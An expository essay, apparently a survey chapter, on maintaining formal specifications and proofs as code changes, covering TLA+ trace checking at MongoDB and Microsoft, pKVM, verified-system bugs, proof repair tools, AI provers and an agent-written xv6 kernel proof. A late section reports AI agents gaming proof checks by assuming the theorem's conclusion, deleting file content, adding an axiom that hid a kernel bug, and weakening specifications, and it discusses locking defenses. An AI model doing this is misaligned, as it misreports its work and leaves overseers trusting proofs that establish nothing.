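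Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, check an invariant of this kind for a Microsoft protocol based on Raft. For any two nodes, the committed part of one node's log must be a prefix of the committed part of the other's. The committed logs ⟨x, y⟩ and ⟨x, y, z⟩ satisfy this, but ⟨x, y⟩ and ⟨x, z⟩ do not, because their second entries differ.

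A model checker called TLC tests such invariants. It starts from the initial states, tries every possible action, and continues from each new state until it finds no more. If a state violates the invariant, TLC prints the steps that led there. Logs can grow forever, so engineers have to set limits. For one specification, engineers at the database company MongoDB allowed three nodes, three terms and three log entries, which gave 371,368 states. TLC covers every order of events within those limits, but its result does not apply to a system with four nodes.

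MongoDB rechecks its TLA+ specifications in continuous integration, alongside its product tests. This catches mistakes in the specifications, but TLC will still pass if a programmer changes only the C++ code.

### MongoDB's two experiments

*eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) describes two attempts to connect MongoDB's specifications to its code. In trace checking, engineers record what the code does during tests and check that the specification allows it. In test generation, they turn the behaviors the specification allows into tests and check that the code passes.

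Engineers tried trace checking on the MongoDB server, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. They checked it against a 345-line specification of how nodes learn the commit point, the newest log entry that a majority of nodes has copied. The specification gives each node a role, a term, a commit point and a log. The engineers changed the server to record these four values whenever it took one of the seven kinds of step in the specification. They ran existing tests on three nodes, merged the records into one sequence of states, and used the model checker TLC to check whether the specification allowed that sequence.

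Two engineers at MongoDB spent 10 weeks trying to check execution traces against the specification, then gave up. Of 423 handwritten tests, 120 failed because they were incompatible with the tracing. The engineers checked traces from only five handwritten tests and one randomized test, and only one trace, from a handwritten test, matched the specification. Davis (2025), however, recalls in a retrospective, *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, that the traces never matched.

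Recording the four values consistently took about a month. The server runs many threads at once and protects its data with locks, which threads must take in a fixed order. Suppose a thread needs locks A, B and C, in that order, to read the log, and a thread making its node the leader already holds A and C. If it now takes B, two threads may end up waiting for each other forever, but if it first releases C, other nodes may see the new leader before the trace records it.

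The specification also differed from the server on purpose. It was written to explain and check the commit point, so it treated an election as a single instant and assumed that there was never more than one leader. In the real server, two leaders can briefly coexist. The engineers spent three of the 10 weeks bringing the specification closer to the code, adding or changing 252 of its 345 lines. A specification detailed enough to compare with the code is harder to check, and probably harder to read. In this case, the number of states rose from 42,034 to 371,368, and TLC's running time rose from two seconds to 14 minutes.

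Trace checking exposed a real fault four steps into a trace, and the mismatch left the remaining 2,683 steps unchecked. The server counted new nodes toward a majority before they had finished copying their data. MongoDB already knew about this and planned to fix it later. The engineers changed the test to avoid the fault. They abandoned the project mainly because they expected every further specification to take nearly as much work as the first.

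Test generation went much better when Hirschhorn tried it on Realm Sync, which let mobile apps change data offline and merge the changes later. MongoDB was rewriting the server in Go while the client stayed in C++, so the two programs had to resolve conflicts in exactly the same way. For example, two users start with the list [1, 2, 3]. One changes the third element to 4 while the other deletes the second. The deletion moves the third element into second place, so the merge rule has to apply the first user's change there. Both users should end up with [1, 4].

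Hirschhorn translated the 21 rules for merging changes to lists, about 1,000 lines of C++, into TLA+ in roughly 40 hours. TLC caught mistakes in his translation. TLC also crashed when one user swapped two elements and another moved one, because the original C++ rule called itself forever. Extensive randomized testing had missed this bug.

He then wrote a program that turned each path through the specification's states into a test. With three users each making one change to a three-element list, it produced 4,913 tests. This matches 17³, since without swaps each user has 17 possible changes: replacing any of three elements, inserting at four positions, moving an element in six ways, deleting any of three elements, or clearing the list. The generated tests covered all 86 branches of the merging code, and the code passed every test. The 36 handwritten tests had covered 18 branches, and a tool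 that generates random inputs had covered 79 after about eight million runs.

The experiment took one engineer four weeks. It succeeded because the merging code was small, had definite inputs and outputs, and closely matched the specification. If the rules changed, engineers could edit the specification and generate new tests for both languages. MongoDB has since discontinued the product, so there is little evidence of how well this approach works over many years.

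MongoDB returned to test generation for its storage engine, WiredTiger. In *Design and Modular Verification of Distributed Transactions in MongoDB*, Schultz and Demirbas (2025) used 332 lines of TLA+ to describe the operations that the rest of the database relies on. For two data items and two transactions, their tool generated 87,143 tests. Generating and running them took about 44 minutes, which is short enough to repeat every night.

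Some early mismatches revealed errors in the specification. For example, one transaction writes a value and prepares to commit at time 1 or later. A second transaction then starts reading the data as of time 3. The first commits with timestamp 2, so the second must see a write that was not there when it began. The original specification gave each transaction a fixed copy of the data, which ruled this out. Without the correction, TLC could find a 27-step sequence in which the larger transaction protocol violated its guarantee of consistent reads.

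The tests don't prove that WiredTiger matches the specification for more data or more transactions than they use, and they don't run several clients at once. MongoDB's *Towards Model-based Verification of a Key-Value Storage Engine* (2026) proposes covering more operations and testing a random sample of paths, because the number of paths grows quickly.

### Trace checking at Microsoft

Microsoft succeeded at what MongoDB had abandoned, with its Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), a platform for cloud services that must remain trustworthy even if the people running the computers are not. CCF has 63,000 lines of C++. Its developers merged an average of 16 changes a week and published a release about every 11 days, so they needed checks that could keep up with these changes without a specialist.

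Howard and colleagues based their consensus protocol on Raft, but changed it so much that nobody had proved the result correct. They adapted an existing TLA+ specification of Raft for it. They say that before trace checking began in spring 2023, they were not confident that this specification matched the code, because different people worked on each and understood the protocol differently. The team had corrected safety violations that existed only in the specification, and the code had bugs that TLC, the TLA+ model checker, could not reveal.

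A test driver already ran the nodes' steps one at a time under a single clock, and it could delay, reorder or lose messages. The team added 15 logging statements, a day's work including changes to the driver, and switched them off in production. They also wrote a second specification that reuses the main one's actions but permits an action only if it fits the next line of the trace. If *T* is the set of behaviors consistent with the trace and *S* the set allowed by the main specification, TLC checks that

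*T* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅.

A trace passes if it matches at least one behavior of the specification, so it can be incomplete. For example, CCF records the length of a node's log but not its contents, and it does not record lost messages. TLC tries the possibilities that the trace leaves open. The MongoDB engineers had considered filling in missing values but feared that this would hide bugs. The CCF team also changed TLC to follow one possibility to its end before trying another. For one trace, this cut the check from about an hour to less than a second.

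Getting most traces to match took about two engineer-months, spread over four months, which was not obviously more than MongoDB had spent. But CCF's test driver avoided much of the trouble MongoDB had with locks, and one team member, Markus Kuppe, had been adding trace-checking features to TLC since the time of MongoDB's experiment. The team was also willing to make the specification match the code, and changed it 107 times.

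The work uncovered six serious bugs before they affected any customer:

| Error in CCF | How the team found it |
|---|---|
| Counted votes incorrectly while the set of nodes was changing | exhaustive check with TLC |
| Leader committed entries from earlier terms too soon | comparing code and specification |
| A follower's rejection could advance the leader's commit point | trace checking, then simulation |
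| An outdated message could make a follower discard committed entries | investigating traces that failed |
| Follower confirmed entries that might conflict with the leader's | investigating the previous bug |
| Departing nodes stopped responding too early, which could halt the system | simulation with a more realistic specification |

The voting error shows why testing had missed such bugs. Suppose nodes A, B and C are handing over to C, D and E. Node A has not heard of the change and wins an election with votes from A and B, a majority of the original three. Node D knows about both groups. CCF pooled them into one group of five, so D could also win with votes from C, D and E, giving the system two leaders in the same term. The correct rule requires a majority in each group, and D has only one vote out of three in the old one. In practice, operators had added or removed one node at a time.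 Any majority of the larger group then overlaps any majority of the smaller one, so the error did no harm, but it could have if operators had started changing several nodes at once.

Specification drift had also hidden bugs. The team knew that both the specification and the test driver oversimplified how nodes leave the system. TLC found the bug that could halt the system only after the team made both more realistic. The team's first fix for the bug that committed entries too soon passed all the tests. Months later, the team updated the specification to represent the relevant entries accurately, and simulation showed that the fix was wrong.

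Trace checking now runs in CCF's continuous integration. An exhaustive TLC check takes too long unless the team restricts it severely, so the team also uses simulation, which explores as many behaviors as it can within a time limit. Once the specification matched the code, the developers began to change the specification before the code. They used this approach to add a message that lets a departing leader nominate its successor.

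Howard and colleagues do not report how many hours this upkeep takes. Applying trace checking to a second specification, which describes what clients can observe, took about one engineer-week, and CCF's own developers did nearly all of the work. MongoDB had expected each new specification to take almost as much effort as the first. CCF's second specification was easier because it was simpler and its authors had written it with the code in mind.

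### More detail only where the code changed

Researchers working on ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates the computers in a distributed system, have handled the conflict between detail and speed differently. In an earlier paper, *Leveraging TLA+ Specifications to Improve the Reliability of the ZooKeeper Coordination Service* (2023), they used TLC to generate sequences of events and forced the real system to follow them. When the system's behavior differed from the specification, they revised the specification, and after several rounds it was accurate enough to use.

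*Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) describes specifications of the same modules at several levels of detail. To check a code change, the researchers combine a detailed specification of the changed module with simpler specifications of the others, which keep only what affects the interaction between modules. Suppose two modules have 1,000 states each in full detail, and so up to a million together. If a simpler specification of the unchanged module has 10 states, the total falls to at most 10,000.

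This suits maintenance, because most changes to a program are local. However, the team must now keep several descriptions of each module consistent. If a simple version leaves out an interaction that the changed code depends on, TLC may miss the resulting bug. Davis notes that programmers also have to connect the Java code to the detailed specifications by hand, matching their variables and controlling the order of events.

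### A specification that runs inside the program

Google developed the hypervisor pKVM to protect the Android kernel and virtual machines with sensitive data from each other. In *Ghost in the Android Shell*, Memarian, Simner and colleagues (2025) specified its behavior in C, the same language as the program, and ran the specification beside the real code during tests. They preferred this to a full proof partly because keeping proofs up to date can be prohibitively expensive.

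pKVM controls which memory each virtual machine can reach through page tables. When it receives a request, an abstraction function reads these tables and produces a simpler description, which lists where each address leads and who may use it. A specification function then calculates what the description should look like afterward. When pKVM has finished, the abstraction function runs again, and the test compares the actual result with the calculated one. If the Android kernel asks to share one page of memory, for example, the permissions of unrelated pages should stay the same.

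pKVM handles several requests at once, so Memarian and colleagues also had to deal with locks. They record each part of the state when a thread takes or releases the lock that protects it, and never need the complete snapshot that caused MongoDB so much trouble. They also left the specification some freedom. It can't predict exactly when pKVM will run out of memory, so the specification function receives pKVM's actual return value and calculates the correct result for that case.

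The method exposed several critical bugs. It slows pKVM down too much for normal use but not for testing. It covers only what the tests trigger, and it can't yet handle a few requests that release and retake locks partway through.

The specification is part of the source code and uses the normal build process, so some changes to pKVM will be hard to overlook. If a programmer renames a field that the abstraction function reads, the compiler should report an error. A change in behavior will cause a mismatch once a test reaches it. pKVM's developers can also read the specification and comment on it because it is written in pure C. Memarian and colleagues describe the effort of maintaining it as reasonable but not zero.

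New features can still go unspecified, and the old tests will keep passing when they do. The specification does not cover how pKVM gives virtual machines access to devices, partly because Google added this in more recent versions. The researchers published their work on a branch labeled for Linux 6.4, so somebody has to carry it over to later versions.

### What a full proof adds

IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar are research systems whose proofs do connect the protocol to running code. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in these three systems, but no protocol errors. They also examined a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, including ZooKeeper, and counted 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Still, the proofs seem to have prevented protocol bugs in the three verified systems,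 and all six of CCF's bugs were in its protocol code.

The proofs did not prevent bugs where verified code met the rest of the system. Verdi's developers assumed that a single read from a network connection would return a whole request, so the server crashed when a read returned only part of one. Verdi also erased its old saved state before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its developers used UDP, a protocol that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could replace a new value with an old one.

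One crash happened in Verdi's verified code. If a follower fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function ran out of memory while collecting the missing entries. The proof did not cover memory use.

The bug most relevant to maintenance was in IronFleet's specification, which did not require the system to carry out each request only once. The code did ensure this, but when Fonseca and colleagues removed the protection by changing seven lines, the verifier still accepted the program. A programmer could make the same change by accident while tidying the code, and an application that moved money might then make a payment twice. IronFleet's developers knew about the gap but did not consider it a bug, because they defined the guarantee differently. They added a comment to explain it.

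A proof can also appear to pass because the check never ran. IronFleet's build tool misread the verifier's output, so if the solver Z3 crashed, the tool reported success for any program, even an incorrect one. IronFleet shipped Z3 with incompatible libraries that made it crash. Fonseca and colleagues recommend regularly giving the verifier something false to prove. Their testing tools, which focus on specifications, verifiers and the unverified code around a proof, can detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

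### Is a lighter specification worth more?

In *Escaping the Quicksand*, Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026) argue that developers should start with specifications that run as test oracles, programs that decide whether an observed behavior is allowed. Such a specification can cover one part of a system at first and grow, and developers can attempt a proof later if they need more assurance. Sewell also worked on the pKVM specification, so he is defending his own approach, but the experience with CCF supports it too.

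The case for trace checking is strongest when code changes quickly, because trace checking at least examines the current code. At CCF's rate of 16 merged changes a week, a proof that stopped passing a month ago would leave about 70 changes uncovered.

But trace checking examines only the behavior that the tests trigger. CCF's tests had already triggered the bug that discarded committed entries, but nobody noticed until trace checking because the tests did not check for the right thing. If no test had triggered the bug, trace checking would have missed it too. This limitation matters more for a hypervisor such as pKVM, because attackers look for the cases that testers missed. Donaldson, who moved from formal methods to randomized testing because it found bugs in programs with millions of lines, still stresses that it provides no guarantees.

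Lighter specifications also go out of date without maintenance. MongoDB's trace checking never reached continuous integration, and CCF's took months of work by people who knew both TLA+ and the protocol. For a product that changes every week and has no budget for proof repair, a specification checked against the code is probably more useful than an out-of-date proof, though not necessarily more useful than a proof that somebody maintains, as seL4's team does.

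In most of these projects, developers favor testing because it takes less of their time. Howard and colleagues chose model checking over proof for the same reason, and suggested that AI-assisted verification might eventually make the choice unnecessary.

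## AI agents that write and repair proofs

AI agents now write proofs well enough to weaken the case for settling for lighter methods. In 2026, two researchers used them to verify an entire operating-system kernel in 102 days. If agents can also keep such a proof up to date, the main objection to verifying fast-changing code becomes much weaker. The evidence so far suggests that they can do much of the repair work but cannot decide what the proof should establish.

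### Repair before language models

An automatic prover normally uses only the current program and theorem, so when a proof breaks, it has to search for a new one from scratch. In *Proof Repair*, Ringer (2021) developed tools that also use the old version and what changed.

In version 8.7 of Coq, now called Rocq, a developer redefined the function that converts integers to real numbers, which broke 18 proofs in the standard library and many in other people's projects. The developer wrote a lemma connecting the old and new definitions and used it to fix most of the library's proofs. The owners of other projects needed the same lemma but didn't know about it. Ringer's first tool, Pumpkin, is meant to extract a patch like this lemma from one repaired proof so that people can use it to repair others.

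Suppose an old theorem states that if *n* ≤ *m* and *m* ≤ *p*, then *n* ≤ *p* + 1. Somebody replaces it with a stronger theorem that concludes *n* ≤ *p*. Proofs that applied the old theorem now fail because the new conclusion has a different form. Given both theorems and their proofs, Pumpkin works as follows:

1. It compares the conclusions and infers that the patch must turn a proof of *n* ≤ *p* into a proof of *n* ≤ *p* + 1.
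2. It compares the proof terms, the detailed objects that Rocq builds from proof scripts. The two scripts are identical in this case, but the terms differ. Both proofs use induction and start with the case where *p* equals *m*. There the old proof establishes *n* ≤ *m* + 1 and the new one *n* ≤ *m*, so the difference is a step from *n* ≤ *m* to *n* ≤ *m* + 1.
3. That step works only for *m*, so Pumpkin generalizes it to *p*.
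4. Rocq checks the resulting patch. In each broken proof, a maintainer can then replace `apply old` with `apply patch. apply new.`

Ringer tested Pumpkin only in retrospect, on a few changes affecting small proofs. Pumpkin can't handle a change that adds, removes or rearranges a theorem's hypotheses. A second tool, for changes to data types, has saved work for people maintaining real proofs and handles projects of about 10,000 lines in seconds.

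*Mostly Automated Proof Repair for Verified Libraries* (Gopinathan, Keoliya and Sergey, 2023) presents Sisyphus, a tool for programmers who rewrite a function without changing its specification. Neither of the previous two tools is designed for this case. Sisyphus works on functions written in the programming language OCaml whose old versions were verified in Rocq.

One of these functions copies a sequence into an array. The original version creates an array filled with copies of the first element and then overwrites them one by one. Its proof needs the invariant that the array always holds the elements copied so far, followed by copies of the first element. For the sequence 7, 8, 9, the array after two steps is 7, 8, 7. The library's developers later rewrote the function to make it faster, so the proof needed a new invariant.

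Sisyphus runs the old and new versions of a program on the same random inputs and matches the points where their variables hold similar values. It uses these matches and the old invariant to generate candidates for the new one, and discards any that are false in the recorded runs. It then tries to prove what remains and leaves the steps it can't prove to the programmer. Gopinathan and colleagues tested it on 14 changed programs, ten of them from popular OCaml libraries. Every invariant it found was valid, and people had only a few easy steps left to prove.

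### Language models on seL4's theorems

Language models don't need a separate algorithm for each kind of change. Two research groups have tested small models on theorems from seL4.

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoReal-Prover, a seven-billion-parameter model trained to write a complete proof and explain each step. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of the same size, trained to suggest only the next step. Isabelle executes each suggestion, and the search continues from the most promising results. Other tools replace nonexistent lemma names with similar real ones and discard any state that has a counterexample. If the search fails, Sledgehammer tries to finish the proof.

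| | AutoReal | Neuro-symbolic prover |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 660 theorems, from one theory file in each of ten categories | about 2,800 theorems, some from parts of seL4 absent from training |
| Success rate | 51.7% | 77.6% |
| Comparison | 27.1% for an earlier system using GPT-4, on different theorems | 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone, on the same theorems |
| Extra help | the definitions and lemmas used in the human proof | Isabelle's automatic tools |

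The neuro-symbolic prover's reported success rate may be slightly too high, because He et al. also report 2,167 solved and 692 unsolved theorems, which gives about 76%. The solved theorems account for only 36% of the lines of human proof, because the prover does best on short proofs. It solved about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines.

AutoReal's success rate also depends on the number of attempts and the part of the proof being tested. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 256 attempts per theorem, and with five attempts the rate was 37%. AutoReal proved only 13 of the 46 theorems from the proof that the C code refines the executable specification. This part of the seL4 proof has to change after almost every optimization.

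Both groups kept the test theorems' proofs out of their own training data. However, seL4's proofs have been public for years, so the base models may have been trained on them. The results suggest that the models did not simply reproduce them. Before fine-tuning, one base model solved one of 105 theorems, and the two used by He and colleagues solved almost none. About 94% of AutoReal's successful proofs differ from the human ones. In the other study, the generated proofs became less similar to the human ones as length increased, the opposite of what memorization would produce. In the strictest test, the prover solved 69.8% of the theorems from three parts of seL4 that He and colleagues had left out of training entirely.

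AutoReal received a more direct hint, a list of the definitions and lemmas that appear in the human proof of each theorem. On a sample of 105 theorems, it proved 54% with this list and 23% without it. After a small change to the code, maintainers could take most of such a list from the old proof, but they would have no old proof to draw on for a new feature.

These results measure how well the models prove true theorems in a finished project, with suitable invariants already in place. They don't show whether the models could find new invariants after a change makes the old ones false, as happened with seL4's reply capabilities.

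### A kernel verified by parallel agents

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) started with only the idea for a proof about xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Its kernel runs on several cores at once and includes a file system, which seL4 leaves to other programs. Agents running Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote the proofs in Rocq.

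The proof covers the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, running on an official formal model of RISC-V processors, so it includes the boot code and the assembly, and nobody has to trust the compiler. The final theorem describes what can appear on the console. For example, if someone types `echo hello world`, the only possible response is `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any output appears, and the project did not prove that processes can't read each other's data. The work exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in a program that runs on it.

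| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Duration | 102 days |
| Rocq written by agents | 1.27 million lines |
| Rocq generated by other tools | 0.33 million lines |
| Agent sessions | 492, with up to eight at once |
| Human prompts | 6,058, with a median length of 13 words |
| Claude subscriptions | under $3,000, plus rented computers |

The $3,000 does not include the researchers' own time. Even if both had worked full time on the project every day, they would have spent about seven person-months, compared with 11 person-years for the original seL4 proof. The two projects proved different things with different tools, but the gap is large enough to suggest a real saving in labor.

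The prompts contained about 160,000 words. Most were short requests to prove a particular function, while the long ones settled design questions, which the agents handled badly. For the file system, the agents first wrote specifications about individual bytes on the disk, which became so long that they couldn't finish the proofs. The researchers made them describe files and directories instead. Several times, an agent added lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof, so the researchers discarded its work and started again with a more precise goal. Three of these cases took three attempts.

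### Which specifications people have to trust

Rocq checks the proofs, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to inspect them. They could also review most of the 85,000 lines of specifications for individual functions less carefully than the final theorem.

Suppose function A calls function B. The proof of A assumes that B meets its specification, and a separate proof establishes this. The proof of A fails if that specification is too weak, and the proof of B fails if it requires more than B does. Rocq combines these results into a final theorem that does not mention the internal specifications, just as CompCert's final theorem does not mention its intermediate languages.

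People have to trust the 630 definitions used in the final theorem, which span 4,627 lines, as well as about 21,000 lines of the official processor model. They also have to trust Rocq and a few tools, such as the script that converts the kernel's binary into Rocq definitions.

This protection covers only what the final theorem states. In xv6, a request to kill process 0 marked an unused process slot, so a future process would die as soon as it started. This bug violated none of the kernel's internal safety invariants. The researchers found it while specifying the system calls, because an accurate description of the behavior looked strange. If they had let an agent write that description and never read it, they might have missed the bug.

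### Checking time and the size of machine-written proofs

A complete build of the xv6 proof takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, and 17 of those minutes are spent listing the axioms that the final theorem depends on. Agents work by editing a proof, running Rocq to check it and reading the errors, so slow checks delay everything else they do.

The researchers repeatedly asked agents to speed up the proofs. One effective method was replacing general search commands with scripts that spell out each step. This goes against Paulson's advice to rely on automation, so the faster proofs are probably more fragile. That fragility is acceptable only while agents can repair the proofs cheaply.

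A machine-written proof can be shortened later. After finishing the work in Rocq, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to translate everything into Lean. The Lean version was about half as long, and Lean checked it about five times faster.

In a more extreme case from mathematics, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), confirmed both that proof and a 76,000-line version posted on November 25. Maintainers can treat a huge first proof as a draft,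 but a kernel's code often changes soon, whereas the Riemann hypothesis stayed the same while people shortened its proof.

### Repair after real changes

The xv6 project also provides the best record of how agents repair proofs when code changes. Because the proof refers to exact addresses in the binary, even a tiny edit to the source can move other functions and break proofs throughout the project. The researchers updated the proof to a new version of the kernel 26 times and could measure 25 of them.

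The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two human prompts. The fastest took two minutes and the slowest 12.2 hours. In the slowest, a new check in the source code required a specification change, and most of the kernel's addresses had also moved. Together, the 25 updates took 39.5 hours, or 1.8% of the project's agent time. Three updates to the processor model took 10.9, 1.7 and 0.8 hours. The longest of these included a bug fix that required new proofs about page tables.

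The agents' 35 minutes on xv6 seems very fast compared with the two or three days people needed to re-prove a small local optimization in seL4. But much of the xv6 work was correcting addresses, which was necessary only because the proof covers the binary, and the agents wrote scripts to automate it.

The 1.8% excludes the hardest kind of maintenance. Kaashoek and Zeldovich write that changing existing specifications took longer than any other part of the work, because so many files depended on them. In one such change, the researchers replaced their model of shared memory with a more realistic one, in which processor cores can see each other's writes late. An agent adapting one part of the proof revised its design for about two days without success. The researchers then had two other agents criticize the plan. After about ten rounds of revision over a few hours, the first agent completed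 the proof in roughly two hours. Changes to widely used invariants took these agents more work than other changes, as they had for the seL4 team.

Few other studies use proofs that broke during real development. In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) compared six real failures from the history of Isabelle projects with six they created by deleting a working proof. They tested a GPT-5.6 model three times on each task under several conditions. In the three conditions that allowed up to four attempts, the model succeeded in all 54 runs on deleted proofs but only 38 of 54 on the historical failures. The sample is small and the researchers maintain the projects themselves, but the difference suggests that tests based on deleted proofs make repair look easier than it is.

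*VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for concurrent programs in Verus. The researchers ran four agent tools, all with another GPT-5.6 model, with a limit of 20 minutes per task. The agents restored 56 to 64 of 75 single proofs. When the researchers deleted all the selected proofs in a module at once, the agents restored only five to eight of 17 modules. A change to a shared invariant also breaks many proofs at once, so the whole-module result is probably the better guide to difficult maintenance. Newer models would probably do better on both tests.

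Machine-written proofs may also be harder to patch than human ones. In Mandiga and Li's refactoring experiment, a one-identifier edit fixed nearly all the eligible human-written proofs but only 58 of 85 proofs (68%) written by three AI provers.

### What a proof checker can't reject

The argument for handing repair to AI is that a bad proof does no harm. Rocq, Lean or Isabelle rejects it, and the agent tries again. This holds only if the theorem stays the same. An agent could "repair" the bank's theorem about withdrawals like this:

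```
theorem never_negative (balance amount fee : Int) (h : 0 ≤ balance)
    (h2 : 0 ≤ withdraw balance amount fee) :
    0 ≤ withdraw balance amount fee := h2
```

The new hypothesis `h2` is what the theorem is supposed to prove, so Lean accepts the proof and would accept it for any version of `withdraw`, including one that leaves every account overdrawn.

Woodcock and colleagues found an agent doing the same thing. In their 180 runs, Isabelle accepted 144 repairs, six of which changed text that the agent was not allowed to change. One added the theorem's conclusion as an assumption, and the other five deleted parts of the surrounding file. All six came from workflows in which the agent could edit the whole file and retry after a failure, and they made up 8.7% of the accepted repairs in those workflows.

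The researchers' tables show that at least four of the six occurred on the one task that no run repaired properly. Similarly, in the xv6 project, an agent trying to verify the function that allocates files on the disk changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, which covered up a bug the agent had not noticed. In both projects, the agents changed the problem when a valid proof was hard or impossible to find. That makes the risk worse than a rate of a few percent suggests, because a proof that keeps failing may be the only sign of a real bug.

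Agents also write weak statements even when no failure prompts them to, as in the first draft of CompCert's translation into Lean. Early in the xv6 project, when specifications and proofs shared a file, agents changed specifications to make the proofs easier, sometimes leaving a function's postcondition meaningless.

### Defenses and what they miss

One defense is to list the axioms a theorem depends on, which Rocq does with a single command. The xv6 project's continuous integration reports this list. The final theorem depends on three axioms: a standard logical principle and two that the processor model needs. An extra axiom would stand out. But `h2` is a hypothesis of the theorem, not an axiom, so the list would not include it.

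Locking the specification catches that change. Woodcock and colleagues compare the original files *R* with the changed files *R*′ under a contract *C*, which states what the agent may edit:

Accept(*R*, *R*′, *C*) = Build(*R*′) ∧ Conforms(*R*, *R*′, *C*)

"Build" means that Isabelle accepts the result. "Conforms" means that every byte outside the permitted region is unchanged, the target theorem is still there, and the files contain no forbidden commands, such as `sorry`, which makes Isabelle accept a theorem without a proof. The rule rejects even harmless reformatting outside that region, but a program can check it without judging what an edit means.

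A stricter version lets the agent submit only the text of the proof, so it cannot edit the theorem. This produced no violations and 29 valid repairs in 36 runs, compared with 31 when the agent could edit the whole file. I would make it the default, since the protection seems worth losing two repairs.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied similar rules in Verus. Their agents were not allowed to weaken a function's contract, change its code, add an axiom or mark an existing function as trusted, and a separate program checked each submission for such changes. The xv6 researchers were less strict. They put each function's specification and proof in separate files so agents could tell what to leave alone, but nothing prevented the agents from editing it.

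Locks don't help when the specification has to change, as it does once the bank allows overdrafts. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes ACDC, a system that repairs a verified compiler and updates its correctness proofs. Its repairs can change a language's formal semantics as well as the compiler's code. Locking the semantics would block some legitimate repairs, so people need another way to tell whether the new semantics are right.

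Tests can provide some of that evidence. The xv6 researchers wrote 77 short programs to compare their formal model with an emulator, a physical RISC-V board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies. In one of the most serious, the model's disk always handled requests in order, but the emulator's disk could reorder them. The proof had assumed a disk that behaved differently from the one xv6 used, so the researchers had to correct the model and revise the disk driver's invariant and proofs. They also ran the kernel and confirmed that it prints something, because a system that never printed anything would also satisfy the console theorem.

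People still have to read the statements that matter, and they can miss a problem that an agent has already written down. Near the end of the project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to archive the plans for completed work. It replied that the proof that files survive a crash was unfinished. The theorem assumed that every reboot started with a fresh disk, so it proved nothing about recovering files after a crash. An agent had recorded this earlier in a long design document, which the researchers had not read in full. By October 2026, the design notes had grown to 165,505 lines, about 36 times the length of the project's own definitions that the final theorem relies on.

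## Formal guarantees as evidence in AI safety cases

Most people who depend on a proof are managers, regulators or customers who never read it. They see a safety case in which the proof is one piece of evidence among many. Such a case holds only for a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and the context can change while the proof stays valid.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

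Suppose the bank's safety case has to show that no withdrawal at its payment terminals makes an account balance negative. Two smaller claims support this top claim. The first is that `withdraw` never turns a non-negative balance into a negative one, and the evidence is the Lean theorem. The second is that no sum overflows inside a terminal, and the evidence is a test report showing that the terminals reject negative requests and very large ones. The argument explains why the two claims together are enough. Engineers often draw such a case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the leaves.

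If the bank buys new terminals, the test report no longer describes the equipment in use. The theorem is unaffected, but the top claim has lost one of its two supports. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (Tim Kelly and John McDermid, 2001) describes a procedure for such situations. The maintainer first finds the element that the change challenges and follows the links up to every claim that rests on it. The maintainer then decides which of those claims actually fail, and finds new evidence or rewrites the argument for them.

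According to *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014), an old claim may become nonsense, stop reflecting how people intend to use the system, or conflict with new data. A claim about the terminals' keypads makes no sense once they have touchscreens. The claim that no account is ever negative stops reflecting the bank's intentions once it allows overdrafts.

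Software can help identify which parts of a safety case a change affects. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an algorithm that takes the old and new models of a system, a record of the differences, the safety case, and a map linking parts of the system to parts of the case. It marks each element of the case "revise", "recheck" or "reuse". With the new terminals, the bank would want it to mark the test report for revision, the top claim for rechecking and the theorem for reuse. If nobody recorded in the map which model of terminal the report was about, the algorithm has no link to follow and will not mark the report for revision.

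Companies in older safety-critical industries do much of this tracing by hand. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016) studies a maker of industrial control systems with hundreds of engineers around the world and more than a million lines of code, some of it derived from 1980s code. The engineers must analyze every source code change before making it. They use a template to record whether the reported problem is safety-critical, how the change affects the system's general functions, and which library items it touches. These analyses become a crucial part of the safety case the company presents to an outside assessor. seL4's continuous integration is much faster, but it can't determine whether a change matters for safety.

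A safety case can also include a claim about its own upkeep. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) has a branch for arguing that the developer handles updates properly. The suggested evidence includes change-control procedures, impact assessments, reviews of past incidents, and minutes of regular safety meetings. For self-driving vehicles, some of the standards such a branch would cite were still immature.

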